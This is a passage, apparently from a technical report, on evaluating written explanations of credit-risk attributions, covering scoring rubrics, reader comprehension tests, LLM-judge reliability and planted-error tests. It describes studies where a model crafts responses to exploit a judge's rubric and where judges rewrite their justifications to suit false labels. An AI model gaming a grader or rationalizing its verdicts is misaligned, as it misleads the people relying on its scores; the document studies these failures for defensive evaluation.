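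Text A uses "and" to connect two opposite effects, savings lowering the risk and the short time in the job raising it. "But" would be a little smoother. The anchor shouldn't lower the score for this, because a missing contrast doesn't mislead readers as long as the text gives the direction of each effect.

The size check has an exception for cases where even the main factor may have had only a slight effect, as in the earlier example of the father's job. The better fix is then to add that no single factor mattered much. A scorer can spot the problem without the table but needs it to choose the right fix.

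The checks on contrast, size and outcome belong to coherence, which the rubric already scores from 0 to 2. Readability can be scored on a similar scale, using the check for terms: 2 for no unexplained terms, 1 for a single unexplained term that doesn't concern the main reason, and 0 for anything worse. Text A scores 2 on both criteria. Text D scores 2 for coherence and 0 for readability, because it calls the main reason "payment delinquencies" without explaining the term.

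Many evaluations use a broad rating instead. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain its decision, and had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The readability rating covers whether an explanation is clear and well structured, presents ideas in a logical order, avoids ambiguity, and makes it easy for the user to understand the reasoning correctly. Because this rating combines fluency, coherence, readability and comprehension, a writer whose text receives a 3 cannot tell from the score whether to replace a word or reorganise the paragraph.

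The readability ratings also differed little between systems. Si and colleagues compared ten large language models, whose scores, converted to percentages, ranged from 90.6 to 99.8 for readability and from 71.6 to 86.1 for informativeness. When three students compared explanations from two systems on 120 samples, they judged 63% of the pairs a tie on readability, but only 41% on informativeness. Most of the explanations may well have been easy to read, but an item on which nearly every system scores above 90 can't help a lender choose between two prompts.

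One advantage of a broad item is that it can catch faults nobody listed. A text could pass all four checks and still repeat itself or bury its main reason in a subordinate clause. The designer can add an unscored open question ("Did anything else make this hard to follow?") and turn frequent answers into new checks.

### Testing what readers understood

The checks describe the text, so researchers still have to test whether texts that pass them inform people. Martens and colleagues did this for credit decisions in the survey of 68 lay readers described earlier. Each reader answered four kinds of question twice, once with a chart and once with a text, and every question was about a different applicant. Three kinds had a known answer, but the fourth, which asked what credit decision the reader would make, did not.

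For the loan texts, a short test could look like this (the questions are illustrative):

| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which fact raised the estimated risk the most? | Missed payments | Main reason |
| Did the savings raise or lower the risk? | Lower | Direction |
| Which mattered more, the debts or the savings? | Debts | Order |
| If this applicant had missed no payments, would the estimate be higher, lower or the same? | Whatever the model returns | Prediction |

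The last question is the most demanding, and its answer key can't come from the table. The +0.18 for missed payments compares knowing that the applicant missed three payments with not knowing how many they missed, so it doesn't give the model's output for an applicant who missed none. The designer should change the input, run the model again and record the result. If that result contradicts what the text leads readers to expect, they will get the question wrong however well the text is written, and the fault lies in the explanation method or in the text's claims about what readers can predict.

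Readers also get some answers right by luck. On a question with two options, half of those who don't know the answer will guess correctly, so if 80% of readers answer correctly, only about 60% knew the answer.

A larger problem is that readers can answer questions from common sense. Most people would name missed payments as the main reason without reading the explanation. A designer can measure this effect by giving the same questions to a group that sees the applicant's details but no explanation. Only the difference between the two groups' scores reflects what readers learned from the explanation. Questions about surprising attributions, such as savings that raised the predicted risk, are more informative because readers who rely on common sense get them wrong.

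An experiment by Si and colleagues shows why the choice of reader matters. During training, they gave each explanation to a small, weak language model and rewarded the explanation if the weak model then reached the right answer. When they used a much stronger model as the reader, the average quality rating of the finished explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that the stronger reader could ignore a poor explanation and still answer correctly, so poor explanations earned rewards. The same would happen if a lender tested its texts on its own credit analysts. (A weak language model is also only a stand-in for a person, so its success doesn't show that applicants would understand.)

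Small studies can detect only large differences. With 68 readers, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A study needs roughly 200 readers per text to distinguish a text that 80% of readers understand from one that 90% understand. A lender can't run a study that large for every explanation, but it can run one for each prompt or template and use the rubric for individual texts.

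### When readers only feel that they understand

A much easier method is to ask readers whether they understood. Martens and colleagues asked participants in three surveys to rate four statements from 1 to 5: that the texts were easy to interpret, that they felt more confident in their understanding with the texts than without, that they understood faster, and that they would like to use such texts. These ratings help show what people like. But in one of the surveys, lay readers saw no other form of explanation, so they had to imagine one to compare the texts with.

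People often overestimate how well they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it among non-technical users of SHAP explanations, in a moderated study with 40 participants and an online study with 107 crowd workers. Participants tried to work out how the model behaved in general from explanations of individual predictions. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

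The participants worked with a spreadsheet of attributions, so the size of the effect may differ for written texts. Fluent text seems likely to make the illusion worse, since readers would have fewer chances to notice that they are lost. Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of electricity forecasts, where confidence rose but accuracy did not improve, though the readers in that study were language models.

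Preferences are even weaker evidence. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention a pilot study in which participants preferred written explanations to SHAP charts on a range of measures. Martens and colleagues surveyed people with data science expertise, and 83% said they were likely to use the texts to communicate with a general audience. This shows demand among people who would send the texts, but provides little evidence about the audience.

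Ratings of how convincing a text is can also depend on whose answers the researchers keep. In another survey, Martens and colleagues showed people images that a model had misclassified and asked them to write two lines on what might have caused the mistake. The participants then compared their own account with one by GPT-4, and more than 75% found GPT-4's at least as convincing. Of 160 respondents, 122 finished the survey and 100 of them passed an attention check. The researchers then removed 18 more for not engaging with the task, for example because they dismissed the model's output without giving an explanation. Removing careless answers is normal, but some of those respondents may have been sceptics, and excluding them would make the texts look more convincing.

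A lender can measure the illusion directly by having readers rate their understanding, answer the questions, and then rate it again. The most useful figure is the share of readers who were confident but wrong, because such an applicant may act on the mistake, for example by paying off debts when missed payments were the main reason for the decision.

### What a coherence reviewer did to 100 texts

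In the experiment mentioned earlier, He and Martens tested using a language model to improve coherence, and comments on coherence left more texts unfaithful.

They took 20 cases, ten for each of the two outcomes, from each of five datasets on student exams, football awards, German credit, diabetes and stroke. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote one text per case, covering the four features with the largest attributions. Five language models then revised the same 100 texts twice, under five designs that differed in the feedback the writer received. Within a design, one language model filled every role, including the extractor.

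In the Basic design, the writer learned only which feature was wrong and whether the error was in its rank, direction or value. The Critic design added instructions for correcting each error, which a language model summarised, and the Critic-Rule design gave the same instructions without the summary. The two Coherent designs added a reviewer that commented on how well the sentences fitted together. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were as follows:

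| Design | Rank agreement, start → end | Sign agreement, end | Unfaithful texts, start → first → second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.905 → 0.990 | 1.000 | 30 → 6 → 3 |
| Critic | 0.905 → 0.960 | 0.993 | 30 → 13 → 9 |
| Critic-Rule | 0.905 → 0.960 | 0.998 | 30 → 10 → 8 |
| Coherent | 0.905 → 0.860 | 0.980 | 30 → 20 → 28 |
| Coherent-Rule | 0.905 → 0.878 | 0.985 | 30 → 22 → 25 |

(The starting count is 30 here and 31 in the check mentioned earlier because the extractor didn't read every text the same way each time.)

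Feedback on faithfulness alone nearly eliminated the errors. With the coherence reviewer, the number of errors fell at first, then rose to about where it had started. Nearly all the damage was to the order of importance. Sign agreement started at 0.958 and improved in every design, and value agreement ended at 0.998 in all five.

The pattern held for the other language models too. This table gives the number of texts, out of 100, that were still unfaithful after the second revision:

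| Language model | Basic | Critic | Critic-Rule | Coherent | Coherent-Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

The reviewer didn't always lower rank agreement, which was 0.922 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at both the start and end of the Coherent design. Some of the reported errors were misreadings. With the five-model vote described earlier, GPT-5's error count in the Coherent-Rule design was 14 instead of 24. Claude's error counts in the two Coherent designs were 23 and 20, still far above its results without the reviewer.

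### Why coherence comments caused errors

The reviewer received the text and a definition of coherence, but not the attribution table. It could see that a text moved from a favourable factor to an unfavourable one and back, but nothing it received showed that this was the order of importance. In one credit case, it asked the writer to move the sentence about other instalment plans after all the positive factors, because the sentence interrupted their flow.

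The writer had the table, but it was instructed to revise strictly according to all the feedback, with no instruction to put faithfulness above coherence. It could therefore receive one request to restore the table's order and another to group the factors by direction. The count may have risen in the second round because the reviewer kept asking for groupings and no correction followed the last revision.

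A difference between the designs makes the reviewer look somewhat worse than it was. Without the reviewer, He and Martens stopped revising a text as soon as it passed the faithfulness check, so the 70 texts that were faithful at the start stayed faithful. With the reviewer, they kept revising every text until the end to see how the reviewer affected texts that were already faithful, so the faithfulness of those 70 could only stay the same or get worse. Some of the new errors may have come from the extra rewriting and would have occurred with other kinds of comment too.

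To find out why texts remained unfaithful, the researchers read them and sorted the causes into five categories.

| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Confusing faithfulness instruction | The writer didn't learn the correct value, or the feedback asked for an order the text already had |
| Extraction mistake | The text was arguably faithful, but the extractor misread it |
| Counterintuitive feature influence | The writer followed common sense instead of the table |
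| Misleading coherence instruction | The reviewer asked for a change that contradicted the table |
| Generation misalignment | The writer made an error with no identifiable cause |

Sorting the texts by cause took some judgment because a text's errors could have several causes, or different ones in different rounds. The researchers started from the final version, traced its errors backwards and chose the dominant cause. They used the last category only for the original texts, where it was the most common cause. In the designs with a reviewer, the main cause was misleading coherence instructions.

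The categories also explain why the best design differed between language models. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the Basic design left 14 unfaithful texts, ten of them due to confusing instructions. The Critic design, which specified what the writer should change, left five, only one of them due to confusing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did well without such detail, possibly because they looked up the right answer in the table in their original instructions.

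When the researchers ran the Critic-Rule design for up to ten rounds of revision, most of the improvement came in the first two. At the end, 27 texts from the five language models were still unfaithful, 23 of them because of extraction mistakes caused by ambiguous wording. Wording that a language model can't interpret will probably confuse an applicant too, so repeated extraction mistakes are a useful warning that an explanation may be hard to read.

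### Which criterion comes first

The rubric scores faithfulness first, and coherence and readability only for texts that pass. Revision should reverse this order, with the coherence reviewer commenting first and the faithfulness check coming last. If the check finds an error, the text should be corrected, and any later change to the wording requires another check. If a text keeps failing, the lender can return to the last version that passed, even though its wording will be clumsier.

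Limiting what the reviewer may change would also help. He and Martens allowed four kinds of instruction, which were to change, insert, delete and reorder. Many of the reviewer's suggestions were good, such as replacing the misplaced "However" with "In addition" and inserting "In contrast" before a factor that lowered a patient's risk. Changes like these affect only the connections between sentences, so a designer could permit them and forbid any that affect the order, direction, value or size of an effect. Removing "reorder" from the list would be an easy start, though nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

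Even an edit meant only to simplify a sentence needs a check. One student's perfect attendance had slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing, and the original text suggested that it "may signal" other factors. The reviewer rightly found the sentence convoluted and proposed splitting it in two. The new version was easier to read, but it stated as fact that the model associates zero absences with unmeasured risk factors. This turned a guess into a claim about the model that the attribution table can't support. The faithfulness check would have missed the change because the rank, direction and value stayed the same, and only the separate count of added reasons would have caught it.

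All these precautions assume that better coherence justifies the effort. He and Martens knew of no reliable way to measure the improvement in coherence, so they judged it by reading a sample of the reviewer's comments. Their experiment therefore measured precisely how much the reviewer reduced faithfulness, but not how much readers gained. A comprehension test could measure that gain by having one group of readers answer questions about the original texts and another group answer the same questions about the texts the reviewer had changed.

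## How reliably people and language models apply the rubric

A lender that writes thousands of explanations will probably have an LLM judge score most of them and have people check a sample. The usefulness of those scores depends on their reliability and validity. A score is reliable if different scorers, or the same scorer on different occasions, give the same text the same score. It is valid if it reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

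A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose two people score the loan texts for faithfulness without seeing the attribution table, and both fail any text that sounds odd. They would agree on nearly every text, but they would pass text B because it doesn't sound odd.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of texts on which two scorers agree, but this can be high even when one of them does no work. If 90 of 100 texts are faithful to their tables and a judge passes all 100, the judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time and misses every error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

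$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement the two would reach by chance if each kept its own pass rate but passed texts at random. In this case, 90% of the texts deserve a pass and the judge passes 100%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.00, or 0.90. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

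A better judge might catch eight of the ten unfaithful texts and wrongly fail five of the 90 faithful ones. Agreement would rise only from 90% to 93%, but kappa would rise from 0 to 0.66. Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. The table below shows results for this judge on three sets of texts, with the same detection and false alarm rates throughout.

| Unfaithful texts in the set | Agreement | Kappa |
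|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.66 |
| 2% | 94% | 0.33 |

As errors become rarer, agreement goes up and kappa goes down, although the judge hasn't changed. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the sets contain similar shares of errors. (The 96% agreement for Explingo's accuracy criterion corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91, with errors in about a third of the texts.)

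Cohen's kappa compares two scorers and, in this basic form, treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of scorers, even if some of them skip some texts, and it can count a gap of two points as worse than a gap of one:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between scores for the same text, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between any two scores in the set. Suppose two scorers rate the coherence of four texts from 0 to 2. They agree on three texts, giving them 2, 1 and 0, but one gives the fourth text 2 and the other 1. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, *D<sub>o</sub>* is 0.25, *D<sub>e</sub>* is 1.39 and alpha is 0.82. If the lower score for the fourth text had been 0, the scorers would still have agreed on three of the four texts, but alpha would have been 0.42.

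Researchers usually report a correlation for scores on a continuous scale, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies. A correlation shows whether two scorers' marks rise and fall together, but not whether the scorers give the same marks. If a judge gives every text one point more than a person does, its scores have a correlation of 1 with the person's, but it would still pass too many texts if the lender rejects everything below a fixed score.

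### Should people judge faithfulness to the model?

Testing a judge against the truth requires someone who knows the truth. The attribution table provides it for faithfulness to the attributions. For faithfulness to the model, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot provide it:

1. If people understood how the model reached its prediction, they wouldn't need an explanation. People who do need one can't tell whether it is faithful.
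2. For similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of explanations with correct labels of "faithful" and "unfaithful".
3. When people rate an explanation anyway, their ratings measure how plausible it is.

They conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness to the model.

The first premise is too strong. A developer may fully understand a simple scorecard that an applicant has never seen, so the applicant needs an explanation and the developer can judge it. People who know only part of how a model works can also judge some explanations. For example, a lender that knows its model has no input for sex can reject any text that gives sex as a reason. But the premise holds for most models that need SHAP, because they combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow. The second premise has a similar exception for artificial models whose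 rules the researchers wrote themselves.

The third premise matters most for a rubric. The false sentence about a student's lack of family support would convince most readers, and adding more raters wouldn't help, because they would share the same expectations.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against evaluating explanations by comparing them with answers that people supplied in advance. They say that a good explanation method should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that human answers bias the evaluation towards what the model should have done. For example, a credit officer's list of reasons would show why the officer finds the applicant risky, which may have little to do with how the model made its prediction.

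The other use is to test whether explanations help people perform a task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not explain the model's reasoning.

With the attribution table in hand, people can judge much of what the rubric asks.

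| Question | What the scorer needs | Can a person answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the values, directions and order right? | The text and the table | Yes |
| Does the text name a feature the model doesn't have? | The text and a list of the model's inputs | Yes |
| Do the sentences fit together, and does the text explain its terms? | The text alone | Yes |
| Is the text convincing? | The text and readers like the applicant | Yes, but the answer concerns plausibility |
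| Did the short time in the job really influence the model? | The model itself | Not from the text and the table |

A person who scores both faithfulness and coherence should score coherence before seeing the table. The questions also need to be narrow, since even experts agreed poorly with each other when Feustel and colleagues asked them for a single rating of factual correctness.

### How closely LLM judges match people

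People's ratings are a sensible standard for an LLM judge on qualities such as coherence. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings for *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, a study of whether quantization makes language models worse at explaining their own answers. Quantization stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. Forty-eight native English speakers rated explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness (whether people can rely on the explanation) and coherence (whether it is clear and sensible and captures the rationale). Three LLM judges, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B, rated the same examples.

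The human raters agreed with one another reasonably well, with an alpha of 0.71 for ordinary written explanations. None of the language models' ratings correlated significantly with theirs. The highest correlations on written explanations were 0.51 for trustworthiness, from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.50 for coherence, from GPT-OSS-120B.

This is limited evidence against the judges, because the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The reported significance levels are consistent with a comparison of only 12 averages, one for each of three model sizes at four levels of precision. With 12 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. On trustworthiness, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B also both gave their lowest average to the version people rated lowest.

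A clearer problem is that DeepSeek-R1 rated trustworthiness higher than people did. Its averages ranged from 4.21 to 5.00, while people's ranged from 2.55 to 3.51. If the minimum average were 4, every version would pass on DeepSeek-R1's ratings and none on people's.

The judges agreed more on coherence than on trustworthiness. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B correlated at 0.82 on coherence and 0.86 on trustworthiness. Gemma3-27B correlated with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.69 on coherence, but its trustworthiness ratings were unrelated to those of either of the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that when explanations differ only slightly, judges may rely on surface features such as fluency and length. If so, some of the agreement between judges could come from a shared bias toward certain kinds of prose.

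The pattern did not hold for counterfactual examples, another kind of explanation in the study, which are inputs with small edits that change the model's answer. For these, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had essentially no correlation on either quality. A lender should therefore test its judges on its own kind of text, one criterion at a time.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) used a legal expert as the standard. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two automatic methods to pick out the passages behind each prediction. Another expert selected passages by hand. The legal expert reviewed all three selections for each of ten cases, 30 documents in total, and decided whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient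 to reach one.

Three language models answered the same questions. The best kappa was 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support, both from Llama-3.1 70B. The researchers describe values from 0.2 to 0.4 as fair agreement. With only 30 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the sufficiency kappa runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be very poor or quite good. Showing the models some of the expert's assessments didn't clearly help. On sufficiency, it raised Gemma-2-27B's kappa from −0.03 to 0.20 but lowered Llama's from 0.40 to 0.30.

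All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The study also has only one expert's verdicts on the passages, so it doesn't measure agreement between experts. If two experts reached a kappa of only 0.50, a judge's 0.40 would be fairly close to that.

The study also supports Jacovi and Goldberg's premise about plausibility. One of the extraction methods, MaRC, scored highest on the researchers' two main measures of faithfulness to the classifier. But the expert rejected seven of its ten sets of passages on both questions, partly because many of the passages were broken fragments. The classifier may have relied on those fragments, and an expert's opinion of them can't show whether it did.

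Results from healthcare studies are more favourable. Li and colleagues found that judges often reached moderate to strong agreement with human experts in studies that compared the two, but agreement varied substantially between tasks. A judge might do well at checking a direction against a table but badly at deciding whether passages justify a legal conclusion, which is a much less definite task.

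### High scores without any attributions

*From XAI to Stories* tests validity unusually directly, using 660 texts that explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The researchers varied the forecasting model, the prompt, the language model that wrote the text and the attributions it received. The language model was given SHAP values, values from LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around the case) or no attributions. Two judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the researchers averaged their scores.

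One of those criteria was accuracy, defined as faithfulness to the supplied attributions, with correct signs and approximate sizes. The averages below leave out one forecasting model that had no SHAP or LIME version.

| Attributions supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
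| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Texts written without access to the attributions scored 4.49 for faithfulness to those attributions, almost as high as texts written with them. The two groups differed significantly only in relevance to experts, and access to the attributions accounted for about 2% of the variation in that score. The choice of writing model affected the scores far more than the attributions, the prompt or the forecasting model did, and DeepSeek-R1's texts scored highest.

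Judged quality therefore depended mainly on who wrote the text. That doesn't make attributions worthless, because this task can be done reasonably well without them. Household electricity use follows familiar patterns, such as higher consumption in winter, so a capable writer can produce a sensible explanation from the forecast and the feature values. The judges may have scored whether the text matched those values, which would be reasonable when no attributions are available. But that score doesn't measure faithfulness to the attributions, even if it is called "faithfulness".

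DeepSeek-R1 also wrote some of the explanations it judged, so part of its lead may come from the marks it gave itself. Averaging its marks with GPT-4's reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

A lender can easily run a similar control by giving the judge text A with another applicant's attribution table. A valid faithfulness score should drop sharply. If it drops only slightly, the judge is probably scoring how well the text is written rather than whether it matches the table.

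### When a judge's reasons follow its score

Many judges write a justification along with the score, but a sensible justification may not mean that the score is right. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether the justification comes from the text. They gave judges pairs of summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by a traditional program that extracts sentences. They changed the labels on the summaries between conditions but kept the summaries the same.

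| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The correct source of each summary |
| Flip | The two sources swapped |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones |

If a judge relies only on the text, neither its ranking nor its justification should change with the labels. The researchers measured how far the rankings moved towards whatever the label favoured. When the ranking stayed the same under swapped labels, they also measured how much the justification changed.

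False and placebo labels reportedly had a substantial effect on the judges' rankings and reasons. Longer wording and a more confident tone could also sway judges, even when the underlying summaries were identical. A judge that keeps its verdict but rewrites its reasons to suit a label is rationalizing, so its justification is poor evidence of how it reached the score. Some of the rewriting could be ordinary variation, since language models often word things differently from one run to the next. Comparing the reasons from two runs without labels before repeating the test would show how large that variation is.

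The most effective remedy was to make the judge record its evidence before scoring. The judge first writes a short note on each criterion, citing passages from the source, and can't edit these notes later. It then scores from the notes alone and finally ranks the summaries. Tapwal and colleagues found that judges were much less sensitive to labels with this procedure than with an ordinary prompt.

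For the loan texts, the judge could copy the words "savings of 9,000 euros raised the risk" from text C, and then the table's entry of −0.07, before giving a verdict. Anyone can check the two copied items without trusting the judge's reasoning. The lender should also remove labels such as "approved by compliance" and the name of the model that wrote the text before the judge sees it.

### Auditing the rubric and the judge together

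A judge that does well with one rubric may do badly with another. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, therefore treat the rubric and the judge as a single measuring instrument. If *J* is a language model, *r* a rubric, *p* a prompt and *x* a response, the instrument is

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

Changing the rubric *r* produces a different instrument even when the judge *J* stays the same. In one of their examples, a judge whose rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer gives a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window, although the shop's policy allows 30. The instrument's fault is more serious than the reply's, because the instrument would also give high scores to similar replies.

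The first of their audit's four parts covers structure. Three language models vote on whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, is internally consistent, relies only on evidence in the record, describes high and low scores concretely, and has a clear scope. A criterion such as "the text is accurate and easy to read" would fail because it covers two behaviours.

The audit tests reliability in three ways: alpha between different judges, the share of verdicts that change when the same judge runs again, and the correlation between scores under the original rubric and under paraphrases of it. It also checks preference fit, or whether the rubric helps a judge predict which of two responses people preferred.

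The last part tests whether someone can cheat the rubric. One language model reads a criterion and writes responses designed to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model, the judge, scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether each response that scored 7 or more is a real exploit. The table shows results for rubrics that judge general chatbot responses, averaged over four datasets.

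| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Verdicts that flip on a re-run | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 38% | 52% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28% | 33% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 14% | 30% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 26% | 46% |
| PReMISE, after repair | 0.52 | 27% | 36% |

Judges agreed with each other almost equally when using Inverse CAI and AgentEval, but attacks on Inverse CAI succeeded much more often. With Auto-Rubric, judges disagreed a good deal, but few attacks succeeded, and the judge tested for repeatability was more consistent than with any other rubric. A lender that reported only one of these figures could easily choose the wrong rubric.

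The repair reduced the success rate of attacks from 46% to 36% with almost no loss of agreement. The researchers had a language model analyze the judge's mistakes and propose edits to the rubric, such as a maximum score for texts with a certain fault or a clause listing what not to reward. For the loan rubric, such a clause might be "Give no credit for the phrase 'in order of importance' unless the order matches the table."

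The success rates are approximate. Three human annotators checked the exploits that the third model had confirmed, and a majority agreed with 72.7% of them, so some attacks counted as successful were probably acceptable responses. Roy and colleagues note that stronger attackers might find exploits that theirs missed. The comparisons between rubrics are more trustworthy than the individual percentages, provided the third model makes similar mistakes on each rubric.

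Preference fit is best left out of the audit when testing faithfulness. Readers who haven't seen the attribution table may prefer text C's prose to text D's, and a rubric that predicted their choice would reward a false statement. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, and a requirement to match the table is such a rule.

### Testing a judge with planted errors

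A lender can measure a judge's accuracy by putting known mistakes into correct texts. The lender starts with texts that people have checked against their tables, then makes several versions of each, changing as few words as possible to introduce exactly one error per version. If a version had two errors, the judge could fail it for the easy one and appear to have found both.

The results below are invented and cover 50 texts. A false alarm means that the judge reported that error in one of the 50 unchanged texts.

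| Planted error | Example | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Text A with savings of 19,000 euros | 49 of 50 (98%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Reversed direction | Text C | 46 of 50 (92%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Wrong order | Text B | 31 of 50 (62%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Invented feature | Text A plus "Renting your home also raised the risk." | 48 of 50 (96%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| False contrast | Text A with "However" before the debts | 40 of 50 (80%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

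The judge detects 86% of the errors overall but misses more than a third of the ordering errors. The lender could keep this judge to check for wrong values and invented features, and use the extractor and a short program to check order.

Because most real texts are correct, even a low false alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose 40 of 1,000 texts have a wrong order. At the rates in the table, the judge would flag about 25 of those 40, along with 96 of the 960 others, so about four in five of its warnings about order would be mistaken. Reviewers will soon start to ignore them.

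Some of the planted errors should make the text sound more sensible. A judge could reject text C without looking at the table, because savings rarely make a borrower riskier. The lender should therefore also take tables in which savings raised the risk and plant the false statement that they lowered it. A judge that catches the implausible errors but misses the plausible ones is relying on common sense rather than the table.

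The test set also needs explanations with harmless changes, such as swapping the order of two nearly tied features or writing "almost half of your income" instead of 48%. A judge that rejects these explanations is too strict, and testing it only on unchanged explanations might not reveal this.

The judge should then score every text several times under the same settings. Five runs are enough to show which verdicts are unstable, and a majority vote can correct random mistakes but not those the judge makes every time. Repeating the test with a paraphrased rubric shows whether the verdicts depend on incidental wording.

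A second judge, preferably from another company, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one judge misses 38% of ordering errors and the other misses 30%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same error about 11% of the time. If both miss the same error 28% of the time, using the two together is barely better than using the better judge alone, however often they agree. When the judges disagree on a real text, a person should look at the table and decide.

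Planted errors are more clear-cut than natural ones, so the lender also needs a set of ordinary texts that people have labelled. At least two people should label each text independently, with the table in front of them, and then settle their disagreements. Their instructions will also need testing and revision. Before the legal study, four experts applied their guidelines to three pilot decisions, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and three new decisions. Namazov and colleagues used the final version for the assessments of the 30 documents.

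The labelled set should include both texts the judge passed and texts it failed, and nobody should use the set to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the measured accuracy will be higher than the judge's accuracy on new texts, as was probably the case for Explingo's Grader. The lender should rerun the tests whenever it changes the writing model, the judge or the wording of the rubric, because the earlier results came from a different setup.

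## What can be checked when the model's real reasons are unknown

Planted errors test whether a judge can compare a text with its attribution table, but not whether the table describes the model correctly. If the table is wrong, a text that matches it repeats its mistakes, and any scorer who relies on the table will pass the text. To find such mistakes, the lender has to test the explanation on the model itself, without ground truth (independent knowledge of the model's real reasons) to check the results against.

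### One applicant, two attribution tables

Every attribution compares the applicant with something, and the choice of comparison can decide which reason comes first. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the lender's model adds 6 percentage points of risk for each missed payment and half a point for each percentage point of debt. One attribution method compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payments and debts of 26% of income. A second method uses someone with one missed payment and debts of 14%. The two people are alike in every other way, and the model gives both a risk of 0.30. (All these numbers are invented.)

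| Feature | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Debt | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| Savings | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Time in current job | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Age of oldest account | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Total | +0.32 | +0.32 |

Text A names missed payments as the main reason, and text B names debt. Text A has a rank agreement of 1.00 with the first table and 0.50 with the second, and text B's scores are the reverse. If the rubric requires the right order, switching from the first method to the second makes text A fail and text B pass, even though the texts, the applicant and the model stay the same.

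Recalculating won't settle which text is right, because each table is correct for its own comparison. The lender should therefore choose the comparison before scoring anything and report it with the score. Others can't check a claim that a text is "faithful" unless it says what the text is faithful to, as in "faithful to SHAP values relative to the average applicant".

### Why attribution methods disagree

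Krishna and colleagues developed several of the rank measures from interviews. They also ran six attribution methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. Data scientists often used rules of thumb to decide which method to trust.

Methods also differ in how they treat related features. Suppose the lender adds the applicant's monthly repayments to the table. Repayments always rise and fall with debt, but the model uses only debt. In Lundberg and Lee's version of SHAP, knowing either figure reveals the other, so whichever is added first gets the whole 0.11, and averaging over both orders gives each 0.055. Debt then drops from second place to a tie for fourth, behind savings and time in the job. Another version changes one input without changing the related one, so it gives debt the full 0.11 and repayments 0.

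The second version is closer to what the model computes. But it requires running the model on data for people who don't exist, such as someone with large debts and no repayments, and the model's estimates for them may be erratic.

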